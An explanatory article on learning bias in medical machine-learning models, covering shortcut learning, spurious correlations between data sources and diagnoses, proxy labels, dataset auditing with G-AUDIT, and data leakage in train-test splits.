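# Learning bias in biomedical AI: how models pick up artefacts in medical data and how to test for it

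## How a medical model can score well for the wrong reason

Learning bias is systematic error, caused by the data or the procedure rather than by biology, in what a machine-learning model learns or in how well it appears to perform. For example, a model built to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays may learn to recognise the hospital that took them, or its developers may test it on patients whose records they also used to build it. In both cases the reported score is too high, and the model does worse on new patients, sometimes no better than chance.

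When a model scores well for the wrong reason, researchers often call it a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst traced the horse's answers to small, unintended changes in its handler's face and posture.

### Training, testing and the usual scores

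Most diagnostic models come from supervised learning, in which developers collect examples with the right answers, called labels, and an algorithm fits a model to them. For a pneumonia model, each example is an X-ray, and its label records whether the patient had pneumonia. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns the grey values of the picture into one output between 0 and 1. During training, the algorithm computes outputs for a batch of pictures, measures their distance from the labels with a formula called the loss function, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step thousands of times over several passes through the data (epochs). The loss depends only on the outputs and labels, not on whether the model used the lungs to produce those outputs.

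Most of the models discussed below are neural networks, whose parameters are arranged in layers. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to combinations of these. The last layer turns the embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image, into a prediction.

A large network can reproduce its training labels by memorising them, so developers hold some data back. They fit the parameters on the training set and use a validation set to choose between versions of the model, such as versions with different values of a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer fixes by trial before fitting. The test set should stay untouched until the end, when developers use it to calculate the reported score. These terms vary between fields. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the middle set "tuning data" because "validation" has its own legal meaning in device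 regulation. Clinical statisticians use "validation" for the final evaluation. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call it internal when the patients come from the same population as the training data, and external when they come from another place, period or setting.

To turn a model's scores into decisions, the user picks a threshold and treats every patient who scores at or above it as positive. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better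 than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk of breast cancer to 100 women, about 20 of them have it.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women recruited after its development, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the women would still be ranked in the same order. But every woman's estimated risk would then be below 10%, the threshold experts often recommend for more extensive surgery.

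### Other meanings of "bias"

In learning theory, inductive bias is the set of assumptions that makes some solutions easier for a model to learn than others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) traces it to the network's architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. Data alone rarely determine a single rule, so every model needs some inductive bias. It becomes a source of learning bias when the solution that is easier to learn is wrong.

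In ordinary speech, bias means prejudice against a group of people. The FDA definition partly overlaps with this, as it covers systematic deviation in a model's predictions for some groups compared with others. Learning bias can produce such unfairness. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models trained only to detect disease carried information about patients' age, race and sex, and performed unequally across these groups. But learning bias can occur without unfairness, since a model that recognises a scanner may perform equally badly for patients of every background. A model may also perform worse for one group for reasons unrelated to recognising that group.

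### Two hospitals

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, where 40% of the patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 5% do. Radiographers at A place a small metal marker in the corner of each X-ray. A model trained on these X-rays learns to detect only the marker. It outputs 0.40 for every X-ray from A and 0.05 for every X-ray from B, and the developer sets the threshold between the two.

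| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Output | Flagged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A | 400 | 600 | 0.40 | yes |
| Hospital B | 50 | 950 | 0.05 | no |
| Together | 450 | 1,550 | | |

The model flags 400 of the 450 patients with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 89%. It leaves 950 of the 1,550 patients without pneumonia unflagged, a specificity of 61%. The AUROC is the share of pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without that the model ranks correctly, counting ties as half. There are 450 × 1,550 = 697,500 such pairs. In 400 × 950 = 380,000 of them, the patient with pneumonia comes from hospital A and the other from hospital B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 50 × 600 = 30,000, the hospitals are reversed and the model ranks them wrongly. In the remaining 287,500, both patients come from the same hospital and tie. The AUROC is therefore (380,000 + 143,750) / 697,500 = 0.75.

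That figure is respectable, but the model contains no information about pneumonia. Within either hospital, every patient gets the same output, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.50. A calibration check would not reveal the problem either, because the predicted risks match the observed rates exactly. Pneumonia is present in 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% and in 5% of those with a predicted risk of 5%.

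The developer may well have tested the model the standard way, by shuffling all 2,000 pictures and setting 400 aside. On average, those 400 include 80 patients with pneumonia and 120 without it from hospital A, and 10 with it and 190 without it from hospital B. Sensitivity is 80/90 (89%), specificity is 190/310 (61%) and the AUROC is 0.75, all the same as before. Random shuffling makes the test set resemble the training set in every respect, including the link between hospital and disease. Testing on ten times as many pictures from A and B would only estimate the same misleading figures more precisely. Scoring each hospital separately reveals the fault, provided that someone recorded where each picture came from. Testing on pictures from a third hospital also reveals it, because none of them carries the marker and the model gives every patient the same output.

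Tests on data from an independent outside source are uncommon. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them (*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, 2026).

Real models seldom rely on the hospital alone, though the pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues came close enough to make the example realistic. More often, a model combines the hospital marker with genuine signs in the lungs. The odds of pneumonia are 400 to 600 at A and 50 to 950 at B, so a model that minimises its error on these data will assign an image from A about 13 times the odds of an image from B with identical lungs. This raises the pooled AUROC above what the lung signs alone would achieve, but the gain does not carry over to a third hospital.

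### Shortcuts

The link between marker and pneumonia is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the dataset but not because of the disease. It becomes a shortcut once a model relies on it to make predictions. Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data they work on. Only some possible rules fit the training data, and some of those fail on new data from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on new data from the same source but fail on data from a systematically different source, where the intended rule still works.

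In one demonstration, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes swapped places, because it had learned position. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training pictures equally well, as would one based on the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. People would expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures specified that, and a test on pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule it learned.

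### Why training favours simple features

The usual loss function, cross-entropy, gives each picture a higher loss the less probability the model assigned to the correct label. In the two-hospital data, a model that used only the overall prevalence of 22.5% would have an average loss of 0.77 bits per picture. Using each hospital's own prevalence instead would lower the loss to 0.63 bits, a reduction of 18%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so the model will come to rely on any feature that provides this reduction.

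Which feature a model learns first depends largely on how hard each one is to learn. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, stacked two small pictures into one and let each half predict the label perfectly. They measured difficulty by the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles. With handwritten digits on top (2.2 layers) and photographs of clothing below (3.9), the network classified 99.95% of new stacked pictures correctly, but accuracy fell to 51%, about chance, when the researchers blanked out the digits. They then replaced the digits with photographs of aeroplanes and cars (6.8 layers), which made the clothing the easier half. Accuracy was 99% even with the top half blanked out. In these tests, the spurious feature (the top picture) did harm only when it was easier to learn than the real one (the clothing).

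Murali and colleagues found a similar result with X-rays. They trained a network on pneumonia images that came mainly from one collection and healthy images that came mainly from another. For a large share of the images, the network settled on its prediction within the first four layers, suspiciously early for a task that radiologists find hard, and heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs. In all their experiments, such signs appeared within two epochs of training, but the accuracy curves that developers normally watch did not reveal them.

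An easy feature can also keep a network from learning a harder one that predicts equally well. In a 2020 experiment described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Shah and colleagues paired every handwritten 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. None of their networks used the vehicles, and swapping the vehicle did not change the predictions. Larger networks, ensembles and several standard remedies did not help. This happens partly because the digits alone bring the loss close to zero, leaving almost nothing to push the parameters towards a second feature. The preference for the easy feature is strong but not inevitable. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes similar two-part images on which changing the network's activation function, the simple operation that each unit applies to its input, steered learning towards either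 half. With enough training, though, the network gradually returned to relying mainly on the simple half.

Would more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule p has a total cost of

L(p) + N × (average loss per example under p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule and N is the number of training examples. With few examples L(p) dominates, and a crude, cheap rule wins. As N grows, a complex rule pays for itself if it predicts better. In the two-hospital data the marker saves 0.14 bits per picture, or about 280 bits over 2,000 pictures, so any description of the marker shorter than that is worth its price.

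More data only sometimes reduces a medical model's reliance on a shortcut. If the disease signs predict better than the shortcut, more data shifts the model towards them. But if knowing the hospital still improves predictions once the model has learned the disease signs, as it does with prevalences of 40% and 5%, no amount of data from the same two hospitals will push the model to discard it. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on coloured digits with small watermarks. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to the digit's shape. In a second set-up, the networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermarks, which predicted better but took more examples to learn. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Their theory assumes cleanly separate features,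 which medical images seldom have, and they expect real models to blend several features instead of switching sharply.

### Present in the data, encoded, used

A model trained on a skewed dataset may not have taken the shortcut, so correlation, encoding and use each need separate evidence. A table of hospital against diagnosis shows whether the two are correlated in the data. The model encodes the hospital if the hospital can be calculated from its embedding, and uses the hospital if its predictions depend on that information.

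Medical images contain much more information than their labels record. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that networks could identify patients' race from chest X-rays. Body-mass index, one possible explanation, predicted race only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.55). Networks also retain such information without being trained to, though the amount varies. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, the frozen features of three disease models predicted age with an average error of 11 to 12 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) ask whether such information affects the diagnosis.

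In *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), a network trained on fetal ultrasound images encoded which scanner had taken each one, but apparently did not use that information until the researchers changed the training data. They first trained the network to tell four standard views of the fetus apart, froze it, and fitted a new last layer to identify the scanner. The new layer reached an AUROC of 0.91, so the network had encoded the scanner. But the directions in the embedding that separated the scanners were almost unrelated to those that separated the views. The researchers then discarded images until roughly 70% of each view came from a single scanner, and retrained the network. The two sets of directions became aligned, a sign that the network was using the scanner as a shortcut. Accuracy on the views stayed about the same, so it did not reveal the change. The comparison covers only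 the last layer and is indirect evidence that the network used the scanner to recognise the views.

EEG recordings of brain activity allow a more direct test. An EEG measures voltages against a reference, and software can recompute the same recording with a different reference without changing the patient or the diagnosis. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) compares two groups of classifiers. The first was trained on data in which a particular reference was associated with abnormal recordings, and the second on data in which the reference was unrelated to the diagnosis. Switching the reference showed that the first group relied on it, which *PhysioTRACE* attributes to the association in their training data.

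A model's embeddings can encode a patient characteristic that a classifier barely uses. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took pretrained networks' embeddings of 230,697 chest X-rays, subtracted whatever varied linearly with a given patient characteristic, and measured how much worse a classifier then detected ten findings. Sex was the easiest characteristic to read from the embeddings (AUROC 0.942), but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read (0.774), yet removing it lowered AUROC by 0.018, the largest loss of the 24 characteristics. How strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding in the data accounted for about half of the variation in these losses.

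The subtraction was linear, and a more flexible network could still predict sex from what remained, with an AUROC of 0.97. Using such information is also not necessarily a fault. Heart failure, for example, enlarges the heart and puts fluid in the lungs, so a classifier that depends on signs of it may be detecting real disease. Kim and colleagues also found that AUROC differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069, while removing race lowered the classifiers' AUROC by only 0.0015, so unequal performance is weak evidence that a model uses race.

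### Bad models and false scores

The faults that lead to learning bias fall into three families, and they differ in what they damage.

Spurious correlations in the training data produce a bad model. If the test data share the correlation, the model also gets a misleadingly high score, as in the two-hospital example. A better test corrects the score but does not improve the model.

Unbalanced data can also produce a bad model. At hospital B, a model that declares every patient free of pneumonia is right 95% of the time but misses every case. Rare cases contribute little to the total loss, so training may settle near that solution. The failure is hidden if the model is scored on accuracy, but clear if it is scored on sensitivity, which is zero. Imbalance can also contribute to problems in the first family, when the rare outcome comes mostly from one hospital or one kind of patient.

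Errors in tuning and evaluation mainly produce a false score. If a developer tries fifty versions of a model and reports the best test result, that result is partly luck. Nested cross-validation is designed to prevent this inflation. The chosen model may be sound, but less good than its score suggests. Evaluation errors can also distort comparisons between methods. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (Khang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which method B beats method A on both easy samples (99% against 95%) and hard ones (60% against 50%). If A's test set is 90% easy samples and B's is 90% hard ones, A scores 90.5% overall and B 63.9%. A developer who relies on the overall scores will choose A, the worse method.

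Data leakage, where information reaches the model in training or testing that it would not have in real use, is one of these evaluation errors, but some forms of it harm the model as well as inflating the score. If scans of the same patient are in both the training and the test set, the score rises but the model itself may be unaffected. If the training inputs include a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis, the model learns to depend on it and fails on new patients who have not yet been prescribed it. These two problems can be hard to tell apart from outside. Khang and colleagues cite a model that predicted lung-cancer mutations from microscope images and looked highly promising. Later analyses suggested that it may have relied on confounders, which would make the model itself unreliable, or that duplicate samples had ended up in both the training and test sets, which would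 only have inflated its score.

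## Checking where the data and labels came from

Before training a model, a developer can collect each sample's history to find duplicates and samples from laboratories that handled mostly one kind of tumour. The first task is to make a table with one row per case.

| Column | What to record | A fault it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruitment | Route into the dataset (screening, emergency admission, published case report) and reasons for exclusion | Controls far younger or healthier than the patients |
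| Date | Dates of the scan and of the diagnosis | Patients scanned in one period, controls in another |
| Place | Hospital, department and, for public data, the original source | A source that supplied mostly one diagnosis |
| Device | Serial number, software version, settings, file format | A machine or file format used mostly for one diagnosis |
| Label | Who assigned it, from what evidence, and what treatment came first | A label taken from the same image that the model receives |

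The developer then compares each column with the label. In the two-hospital example, this would reveal the gap in pneumonia rates before anyone trained a model. It also helps to compare the columns with each other and with the population in which doctors will use the model. The developer has to judge which associations are to be expected. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) gives the example that the mix of diagnoses may well vary with patients' age, but the choice of slide scanner should not.

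Developers who download a dataset often cannot fill in the table. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) cites a review that rated every COVID-19 prediction model it covered at high risk of bias. Models that diagnosed from images usually received this rating because their papers did not explain how the researchers had chosen controls, which patients had been scanned, or how the images had been labelled and checked.

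### Cases from one source, controls from another

When a disease is new or rare, the quickest way to build a dataset is to take cases from wherever they exist and controls from an archive. Anything that differs between the two sources then predicts the disease, including the scanner, the file compression and the patients' ages. If every case comes from one hospital and every control from another, a model could get a perfect score by detecting the hospital instead of the disease. Scoring each hospital separately wouldn't reveal this, because neither has both cases and controls.

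Many researchers built COVID-19 datasets this way in 2020. For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for papers and preprints from January to early October of that year on models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212, kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts, and kept 319 of those after reading them in full. Only 61 (62 in the published version) described their methods well enough for a detailed review. Roberts and colleagues judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use. They rated the risk of bias in patient selection as high in 45 of the 61 papers, unclear in 10 and low in 6.

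Sixteen of the 61 papers took their controls from the same public collection of pneumonia X-rays. Its patients were children aged one to five, which the papers commonly failed to mention, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could score well on such data by telling children from adults. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Maguolo and colleagues removed the lungs from the X-rays. The rest of the image was enough to identify which public dataset it came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.9997, and to diagnose COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68. DeGrave and colleagues found that trained COVID-19 models did rely on such shortcuts.

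Other differences between sources are harder to notice. Radiographers usually X-ray a standing patient from back to front, but they X-ray someone too ill to move from front to back, so a model can infer something about the severity of the illness from the view alone. Images taken from journal articles probably over-represent unusual and severe cases. Contributors had also converted many public images from DICOM, the hospital format that stores the scanner's settings with the picture, to compressed formats such as JPEG. If only one group of patients had their images converted, a model can use the compression to tell the groups apart. Without the scanner's settings, nobody can fill in the device column afterwards.

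About half of the papers (32 of 61) used public data. Anyone could upload images to many of these collections, and nothing guaranteed that the COVID-19 cases were confirmed. Some were what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein" datasets, assembled from other datasets and redistributed under a new name. The compilers of one had merged several collections without noticing that one of them already contained another. A developer can then train on one dataset and test on another without realising that they share patients. One of the reviewed papers claimed external validation on a dataset that already included both of its training sets. The place column should therefore give each image's original source, not just the name of the download. Roberts and colleagues also recommend keeping a copy of the exact version used, because public datasets change.

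A high risk of bias means that a study's design could produce a false result, but the reviewers did not show that it had. They also excluded 258 papers for poor documentation, which is weak evidence about whether those models worked. Still, when the controls are children, a reader cannot tell a good model from a useless one. The problem extends beyond the pandemic. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026) rated public collections of at least 100 cases and found selection bias in 57% of them.

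### Two machines of the same model

Recording a scanner's make and model may not be enough. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four photoacoustic devices of the same model. These devices send laser pulses into tissue and record the ultrasound waves produced when the tissue absorbs the light. The researchers found that each device left its own "fingerprint" in the images, through differences in noise, laser energy and faulty sensors.

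The calf images of 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease came from two of the devices. Bender and colleagues corrected these images in several steps, which removed much of the visible difference between the devices, but a network could still tell the devices apart perfectly (AUROC 1.0). When the images were cropped to a patch of tissue 3 mm square, the AUROC was still 0.98 with all six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

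A fingerprint does not harm a diagnosis as long as it is unrelated to the disease. Bender and colleagues tested what happens when it is related by training disease classifiers on subsets of the data with different values of φ, a correlation between device and disease that runs from −1 to 1. When φ was 0 in the training data, the classifier did about equally well on both devices, and its AUROC stayed stable whatever the correlation in the test data. When φ was −0.5, the AUROC was high only on test data in which the correlation was at least as strong, and it fell steadily as the correlation weakened or reversed. At the extremes of φ, the predictions depended on the device alone.

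Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25 between device and disease, which is easy to reach by accident. If half the participants are ill and each device scans half the participants, 62.5% of the people scanned on one device are ill and 37.5% on the other. In the two-hospital example, the correlation (φ) is about 0.42. The classifiers were probably so susceptible because the device was very easy to recognise and the disease was harder (AUROC about 0.77). Murali and colleagues found that spurious features do harm under these conditions. The two devices were different versions of the same device model, so some of the effect may come from the version and not from the individual machine.

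Using a single device does not remove the risk, because sensors degrade, membranes age and engineers update the software. Suppose researchers scan all the patients from January to June and all the healthy volunteers from July to December, and a sensor fails at the end of June. The broken sensor then leaves a streak in every volunteer's image and in no patient's. The place and device columns are identical for everyone, so only the date column reveals the problem. Bender and colleagues describe this risk as plausible but did not test it. Recruiting patients and volunteers in parallel guards against it and takes little extra effort.

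### Labels that stand for something else

Some labels are unreliable. A negative PCR test does not rule out COVID-19, for instance, and the papers Roberts and colleagues reviewed seldom recorded the time between test and scan. In a few papers, the labels came from the same images that the model received. The score then measures how well the model agrees with someone's reading of the image, which is an easier task than detecting the disease. A label can also be accurate but not record what the doctor needs to know.

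*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the systems learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than average. A hospital following the rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. The labels recorded what happened to patients after treatment, but hospitals needed to know what would happen without it.

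The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use. They could have corrected the asthma rule but could not tell what similar rules the networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later analysed another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Their model adds up a separate risk curve for each of 46 features, plus a few for pairs of features, so that a doctor can inspect and edit every curve. It did slightly better than logistic regression (AUROC 0.857 against 0.843), but it learned the asthma rule again. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or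 more aggressive care.

Testing on held-out patients does not expose this fault, because they received the same care as the patients in the training set. External validation may also miss it if the other hospital sends asthmatic patients to intensive care too. Finding it requires knowing what happened to patients between the measurements and the outcome, so treatment belongs in the label column.

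The same dataset shows how a missing value can carry information. The database recorded a 0 when staff had not measured something or had assumed it was normal. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, and nobody had a recorded value between 40 and 120. The model assigned a lower risk to patients with a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order it for people who look well. If so, the model is relying on a doctor's impression of the patient, and it would lose that information at a hospital that runs the test on everyone.

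In other cases, developers choose a label because it is easy to obtain. US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one that predicted the cost of a patient's care and used this as a measure of the patient's need for care. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, partly because access to care is unequal. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

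An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would have the same fault, so no test against the cost label could reveal it. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, a separate measure of health. According to Chicago Booth Review, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, and this change reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. A developer who has to use a substitute label can run a similar check by measuring the real quantity in a sample of patients and seeing whether the substitute relates to it the same way in every group.

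### Ranking the columns with G-AUDIT

Comparing each column with the label by eye is slow when there are dozens of columns, and it does not show whether a model could recognise the attribute in an image. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed a method called G-AUDIT, described in the preprint *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025). ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its publication in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026. For each recorded attribute A, such as the hospital or the patient's age, the method calculates one number for how closely A is related to the label and another for how well a model could recognise A in the image.

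Utility is the amount of information that the attribute gives about the label Y:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the two-hospital example, the utility of the hospital is the 0.14 bits per picture that the marker saved. Calculating it requires only the table, without images or model training. G-AUDIT adjusts the result for chance and rescales it so an attribute that fully determines the label has a utility of 1.

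Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. To measure it, the auditor divides the dataset into several parts, trains a network on all but one of them to predict the attribute, and applies it to the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives every case a prediction, Â, from a network that was not trained on that case. The detectability score is the mutual information between the true attribute and these predictions, MI(A;Â).

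This calculation can mislead when the attribute is related to the disease. If most malignant moles come from one clinic, a network can guess the clinic by recognising malignancy, even if the clinic left no trace in the image. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, demonstrated this with a mark that did not exist. They left a set of skin images unchanged but listed some of them as carrying the mark, choosing malignant ones more often. When the link with malignancy was reasonably strong, networks "detected" the imaginary mark well above chance. The remedy is to measure detectability among cases with the same label:

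CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y)

For the imaginary mark, this value was indistinguishable from zero. The stricter measure could still pick up real but faint traces, such as noise so weak that a network detected it with an AUROC of only 0.71.

G-AUDIT achieves the same by training a separate network for each label value. It trains separate networks only when the disease affects the input, as a tumour affects an image. When the input helps cause the outcome, as when illness leads to death, separating cases by outcome would create false associations. For example, among patients who died, those without serious injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in the population.

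Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to the ISIC 2019 collection of 25,331 skin images, labelled malignant or benign. They left out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
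| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size ranked above every patient characteristic. Image height has no medical meaning, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. The networks could recover the original height even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit. Skin colour was moderately detectable but gave no information about malignancy in this dataset, so using it as a shortcut would not improve a model's predictions.

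ICT&health describes how such a pattern can arise, using the example of two clinics with different cameras. One mainly treated people at high risk of skin cancer, while the other was a general dermatology practice with far fewer cases. One of the clinics also regularly placed rulers in its photographs to track the growth of moles. In an audit of HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin images from two sites, Pavlak and colleagues ranked the source of the image as a greater concern than skin colour, rulers or ink marks. A careful reviewer would notice the rulers but could easily miss the difference between the two sources of images.

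The method also works on text. In an audit of 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for stigmatising language about patients, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. Specialty was closely tied to both, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. An audit limited to race and sex could have misattributed a pattern that came from the specialty.

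Drenkow and colleagues audited 34,386 intensive care patient records with 40 features, used to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were markers for missing values, such as a negative number in place of a missing temperature. Ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure were also highly detectable. An attribute that is already a column in the input should be easy to detect, so with tabular data the harder question is what each column means. Ventilator use is a sign of severe illness, but it is also a treatment that someone chose to give. As with asthma, the two can't be separated using the data alone, and a clinician has to decide whether the model should use the attribute.

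### How much could a shortcut cost?

Neither number has a natural threshold for concern, so Drenkow and colleagues added an optional step that translates utility into a loss of AUROC. They insert an artificial, perfectly detectable attribute, such as a watermark, and link it to the label with a chosen utility. They train a model on these data, then test it on images where the link is fully reversed, so that every benign image has the watermark and no malignant one does. When the artificial attribute's utility matched that of year or image size in the skin data, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. The estimated loss was as large for some attributes in the intensive-care data.

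Even a utility as low as 0.05 means that, for an attribute with two values and a label that splits the cases evenly, about 63% of the cases with the attribute are malignant, compared with 37% of those without it. That is a correlation of about 0.26, close to the level at which Bender and colleagues already saw biased classifiers.

The loss of 0.2 is an approximate upper limit, because real attributes are rarely perfectly detectable and a new hospital is more likely to lack the link than to reverse it completely. A high rank also doesn't prove that a particular model uses the attribute. There is some evidence that the ranking predicts harm, though it comes from artificial marks that Pavlak and colleagues added to skin images. Attributes with higher utility caused larger losses. Among attributes with equal utility, the more detectable ones caused larger losses (rank correlations of 0.72 to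 0.80).

G-AUDIT's main limit is that it can test only recorded attributes. The skin dataset had no column for the camera, and the audit found signs of a camera effect only because image size happened to reflect the camera used. G-AUDIT would have had little to test in the COVID-19 images that had lost their scanner settings. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), a toolkit that searches for shortcuts in a model's embeddings, also depends on recorded attributes. Its developers had to reduce race to White and non-White because some groups were small, and this may hide patterns specific to one of those groups.

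G-AUDIT also scores each attribute separately, so two attributes that predict the label only in combination can both rank low. It doesn't test whether the label measures what it is meant to measure. On the care-management data, it would have measured how well each attribute predicted a patient's costs, but it would not have revealed that cost was a poor measure of need.

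## Splitting and preparing data without leaking the answer

Once a developer knows where the data came from, they divide the data into training, validation and test sets and prepare them for the model. Preparation includes filling in missing values, putting measurements on a common scale and choosing which ones to keep. Mistakes in either step can cause data leakage.

Leakage can happen in several ways. Records in the test set may be related to records in the training set because they come from the same patient, are copies of each other or share a hospital. A feature recorded after the outcome may reveal it. The developer may also run a calculation on the whole dataset before splitting it, so that the training data contain information about the test patients. Choosing a model's settings by their score on the test data is also a leak, but it happens during tuning rather than data preparation.

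*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews that had found leakage in published papers. One review found it in 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology, and another in 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry. The July 2022 version of the list covers at least 275 affected papers, in fields including toxicology and satellite imaging. These figures don't measure how common leakage is in medicine, because people tend to review fields whose results they already doubt. The count is also broad, since it includes all 62 papers from the COVID-19 review by Roberts and colleagues, where many of the faults were in the choice of patients.

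### Related records

Many patients contribute more than one record, such as follow-up scans or hundreds of small tiles cut from one microscope slide. If the developer splits the data by record instead of by patient, the same person's records end up in both the training and test sets.

A public collection of electrohysterograms, recordings of the uterus's electrical activity made through electrodes on the abdomen, shows how easily the answer can leak. It has a half-hour recording from each of 300 pregnant women, 38 of whom gave birth preterm (before 37 weeks). Suppose a developer cuts each recording into ten segments, shuffles all 3,000 and sets a tenth aside for testing. For each test segment, on average about eight of the nine other segments from the same recording will be in the training set. A model can then score well by recognising a woman's signal and repeating the outcome it saw in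 training, without learning anything about preterm birth. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) found 24 machine-learning studies that used this collection, and flagged two for this risk because they classified segments. Developers can avoid the problem by assigning patients to the training and test sets before cutting up the recordings.

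Checking patient numbers does not find every duplicate, as the repackaged COVID-19 datasets showed. Khang and colleagues use the term "doppelgänger problem" for test cases that are nearly identical to training cases. This can happen without any mistake, because two different patients can yield almost identical samples, but it still makes the test easier than it looks. DeepFam, a program that predicts what a protein does, performed well on proteins that closely resembled its training examples but poorly on less similar members of the same families. Simpler methods could often handle the easy cases too.

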